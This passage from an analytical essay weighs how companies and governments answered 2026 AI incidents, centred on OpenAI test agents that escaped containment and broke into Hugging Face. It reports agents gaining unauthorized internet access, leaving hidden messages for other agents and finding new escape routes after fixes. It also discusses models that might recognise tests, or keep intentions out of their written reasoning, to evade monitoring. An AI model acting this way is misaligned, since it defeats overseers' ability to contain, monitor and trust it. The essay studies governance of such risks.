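Two days is hardly enough time to write such bills, so legislators had probably drafted much of the text in advance. In Kingdon's terms, the incident opened a policy window for proposals that already existed. A kill switch is a limited remedy for misalignment because somebody must first notice that the system is dangerous.

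On July 28, a week after the disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and soon more than 1,200. Signers included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, as thezvi notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

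The signers wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. They did not ask any company to slow down yet, so their request was more modest than the headlines suggested. Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy and had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause but wanted the option of one later. The signers said that intense competition prevented any company from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* adds that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials, and that OpenAI helped shape the letter's wording.

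### What OpenAI gave up

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on August 26, called the incident a "warning shot" for the company and the world. By then, OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, on the latest models it planned to release, and had moved staff to security and alignment. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reports that the pause lasted a little more than two weeks for one model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold.

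Some of OpenAI's changes only strengthened containment. It isolated its tests better from the internet and told staff to pause a model's activity if they couldn't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert was a false alarm. Other changes addressed the cause. The company began rewarding models for stopping safely when a task was impossible, and training them to distrust instructions from agents that had no authority over them.

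OpenAI reported a second pause in a November post, *Managing frontier AI risk*, saying it had stopped training and testing its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 after a research model gained limited internet access. On September 28, it also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026) reports that the model had failed to meet safety standards in internal tests. According to Reuters, OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short in alignment tests in particular.

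This shows that a company will sometimes sacrifice a product because of evidence of misalignment, which several of Wei Dai's critics doubted. But the sacrifice may have been too small. The two training pauses together lasted less than a month, which might be enough if the problem was mostly poor containment, but would hardly matter if solving alignment takes several more years of research.

### The call for pacing

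In his September 12 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked the whole industry to slow down. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the Hugging Face incident had shown what misaligned agents would do together. He accepted that the incident had hurt nobody and done minimal economic damage, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned and more capable group of agents could take over much of the world's networked computing and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

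His plan had three steps:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, which would not slow anything by itself but would let outsiders verify that a slowdown was happening. Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported the essay.

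Musk had signed a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, but Amodei and Altman had not. Amodei explained that researchers could not have learned much about alignment from the models of 2023 because they were too weak, so nobody would have known what to do with the extra time. By 2026, he thought, models misbehaved in ways worth studying, and an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His argument is good for failures that existing models show, but weaker for flaws that would appear only in more capable systems.

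On September 14, Trump called an AI takeover a "hoax" and asked when the leaders of any industry had ever requested regulation that would bankrupt them. AI leaders may have asked for regulation because they were frightened, or because a joint slowdown wouldn't bankrupt them and might even protect the companies already in front. Hindustan Times' *‘Will be bigger than internet’: Trump advocates for AI amid ‘doomsday’ warnings* describes posts in which Trump also complained that China would not stand in AI's way.

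American companies and policymakers feared that slowing down alone would give China the lead. Chinese developers also publish models that anyone can download, which no single company or government can control. Because of these concerns, Amodei made agreement with authoritarian governments a separate step, and he warned that such an agreement would be hard to verify. Some ways for competitors to coordinate a slowdown may also be unlawful without government support, so the companies could not simply agree among themselves.

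Other objections were about money and timing. Axios estimated that about 40% of the American stock market was tied to AI, and Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said Congress could not rush legislation. Some people thought pacing was far too little, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 15 days after his "hoax" posts, Trump signed an agreement with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. The companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, to have an internal team and an outside auditor check those controls, and to have a board committee make sure problems were fixed. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard,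 2026) quotes a line in the agreement that leaves open the possibility of making these steps law "over time".

The accord at least addressed the right problem, since companies agreed to monitor alignment, among other things. But NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) reports that it set no penalties and did not settle who would choose the auditors or what standards they would use. Trump called it "morally binding". Musk described it as companies grading each other's homework, which he considered better than each grading its own.

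Earlier the same day, Trump had promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI, according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The signers also disagreed about the danger. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Zuckerberg had played down the fear of runaway AI and stressed each company's responsibility for its own products. Amodei said after the meeting that how to address the risks was still under discussion.

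### Subpoenas, an election and unfinished bills

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, had more legal power. CBS News reported in October that the agency had confirmed sending subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI, in an investigation that began in the summer and reportedly covered safety incidents and safeguards. The companies had to respond. But the FTC was using its existing power over unfair or deceptive business practices, which lets it punish a company for misleading people about safety. It might not be able to do much about a company that honestly described a dangerous model.

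Abroad, six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings of serious incidents. The Next Web reported that the text contained no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed.

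Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 3 elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives them at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate from January. Overriding a Trump veto of an AI bill would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, two-thirds of each, so Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to join them.

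By early December, the year's incidents had not led to any binding federal law on frontier AI. Lori Trahan, the Democrat behind the FRONTIER Act, was rewriting it and might go ahead without Jay Obernolte, her Republican co-author. More than two dozen House members from both parties had formed a caucus on AI safety, which planned to investigate incidents quickly and advise Congress on them. According to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), legislators still had not agreed on which ideas should go into a final bill or whether federal rules should override state ones.

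Some states had moved faster. Illinois passed a law in July that requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers, though the audits don't start until 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

### Fast responses and enforceable ones

The table sets each response against the event that most plausibly prompted it.

| Response | Delay | Legal force | Relevance to alignment |
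| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restricted release of Mythos Preview | None | Company decision | Low: limited misuse |
| Executive order | 56 days after Mythos | Voluntary for developers | Low: tested hacking ability |
| Export-control directive | Unknown | Binding for 18 days | Low: prompted by a jailbreak |
| AI Kill Switch Act | 2 days after the July disclosure | None unless it passes | Moderate: allows a shutdown |
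| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | 7 days | None | High: sought time for safety work |
| OpenAI's first training pause | Weeks | Company decision | High: included alignment training |
| Amodei's call for pacing | 53 days | None | High: sought time for alignment |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Before release | Company decision | High: followed alignment tests |
| White House accord | 70 days | Voluntary | Moderate: monitoring without standards |
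| FTC subpoenas | Three months at most | Binding, for information | Indirect |
| Paris Call | 111 days | Voluntary | Moderate: testing "where appropriate" |

None of the responses in the table was both legally binding and directly about alignment. Those most relevant to alignment came from companies and their employees, who could reverse them at any time.

### Did the visible failures work?

Supporters of the mobilisation hypothesis can cite the response to an incident that hurt nobody. Legislators from both parties introduced bills within two days. Within two months, executives who had ignored the 2023 pause letter were asking for a slowdown. The president, who had refused in May to sign a voluntary order about hacking, signed an accord in September that mentioned alignment.

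The lack of a federal law by December 4 is also weaker evidence of governance failure than it seems, because OpenAI's disclosure was only 136 days old. Congress took eight months to pass the 1938 drug law and about 21 months to pass a law after the second 737 MAX crash. The House also had only one working week between mid-September and the 2026 election. Nat Purser, who campaigns for compulsory audits of AI developers, told the Associated Press that she was more optimistic about federal rules than she had been a year earlier.

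The compounding hypothesis is consistent with all of this, because it allows for real responses that are too small or too late. At METR's latest rate, time horizons more than doubled in those 136 days. The government also used its strongest powers in response to a jailbreak, a misuse problem, and found no comparable power to use when models attacked a company without being told to. If that is typical, officials act most forcefully on dangers that fit the powers they already have. Misalignment fits those powers badly because it can do harm without a foreign buyer or a criminal.

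This comparison is only suggestive, though. The June directive applied to a company that was fighting the administration in court, so politics may explain its severity. OpenAI also began to restrain itself after the July incident, so officials had less reason to intervene.

Nobody knows how hard alignment is, so the events of 2026 show how much governments and companies did, but not how much they needed to do. Their short pauses, voluntary audits and unfinished bills would be a passable start if alignment is easy and a serious failure if it is hard. We are even less able to tell from one year how the actual and required responses would compare if alignment were harder.

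### What else was driving events

Many of these responses had other causes too. In his essay, Amodei gave the acceleration of AI research as his first reason for pacing, ahead of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI said it had strengthened its safeguards both because of the incident and because of what its upcoming Astra model could do, so it might have slowed down somewhat even without the break-in.

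Public opinion had turned before July. In June, CSIS described polls in which Americans overwhelmingly wanted the federal government to regulate AI, even if that hindered innovation somewhat. It said their worries included jobs and data centres. By September, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, according to a poll cited by Associated Press. But people can think this because they fear for their jobs or electricity bills, without having heard of misalignment.

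Data centres probably mattered most at the local level. The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda* cites an August survey in which 75% of the public opposed building them in their own communities. In November voters approved more than 40 ballot measures to restrict them, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Such measures might slow AI a little by making computing power scarcer, but that effect wouldn't depend on whether any model was misaligned.

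Whether AI changed how people voted for Congress is disputed. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, but Transformer concluded after the election that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. These findings can both be right. If, for example, 50 of the 56 in every 100 voters would have supported the same party anyway, the issue changed at most six votes per 100, and those changes could have cancelled out. The question also combined AI with data centres, so the poll doesn't show how many people were thinking of AI systems that escape control.

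Some of the new AI rules were about China rather than misbehaving models, so counting them all as responses to the incidents would overstate the incidents' effect. Huang resigned from Nvidia in November over an affair with a woman whom American officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset, and returned 11 days later after Trump lobbied the board. The scandal strengthened a bipartisan push for tighter controls on chip exports. On November 16 the Commerce Department issued a binding rule against renting restricted chips to Chinese developers through data centres abroad. The Associated Press linked the new urgency in Congress in December partly to Huang's testimony.

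If Congress passes a strong law in 2027, the change of party will also make it hard to tell how much the incidents of 2026 contributed. Democrats were already more willing to regulate AI, and they would have gained power in January whatever the reason they won.

### The failures nobody noticed

Every response described here began with something people could see. The weeks before anyone outside OpenAI knew of a problem may therefore be the most informative about hidden failures. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed unauthorized internet access and an agent leaving messages for other agents. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage, which staff treated as a security problem. They closed the gaps they knew about, rebuilt the affected service and restarted the tests, but within days the agents had found another way out. According to OpenAI, the people leading the response to the outage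 did not know about the message board or how much the communication between agents mattered.

For several weeks, OpenAI had evidence of misalignment but repaired only the part that looked like an ordinary software fault. Wei Dai expects leaders to respond much like this to problems they only partly understand. This was a mild case, because the rest of the problem became obvious in July.

Better monitoring can reveal some hidden failures. Before the incident, OpenAI monitored models' written reasoning in many training runs, but not in those tests. It later found that the monitoring it had in place by late August would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face, though that monitoring had the benefit of hindsight. OpenAI now requires such monitoring whenever its most capable models use tools in training or tests. It would help much less with a model that left its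 intentions out of its written reasoning.

The small amount of harm also limits what we can learn from these incidents. OpenAI was able to study the July incident for five weeks, publish its findings and retrain its models. If a failure stayed hidden until a system was much more capable, there might be no time for this.

Even the most encouraging decision of the year, OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, depended on the model failing its tests. If the model had recognised the tests and behaved well during them, OpenAI would probably have released it in October as planned, and there would have been no incident, bill or pause to record.
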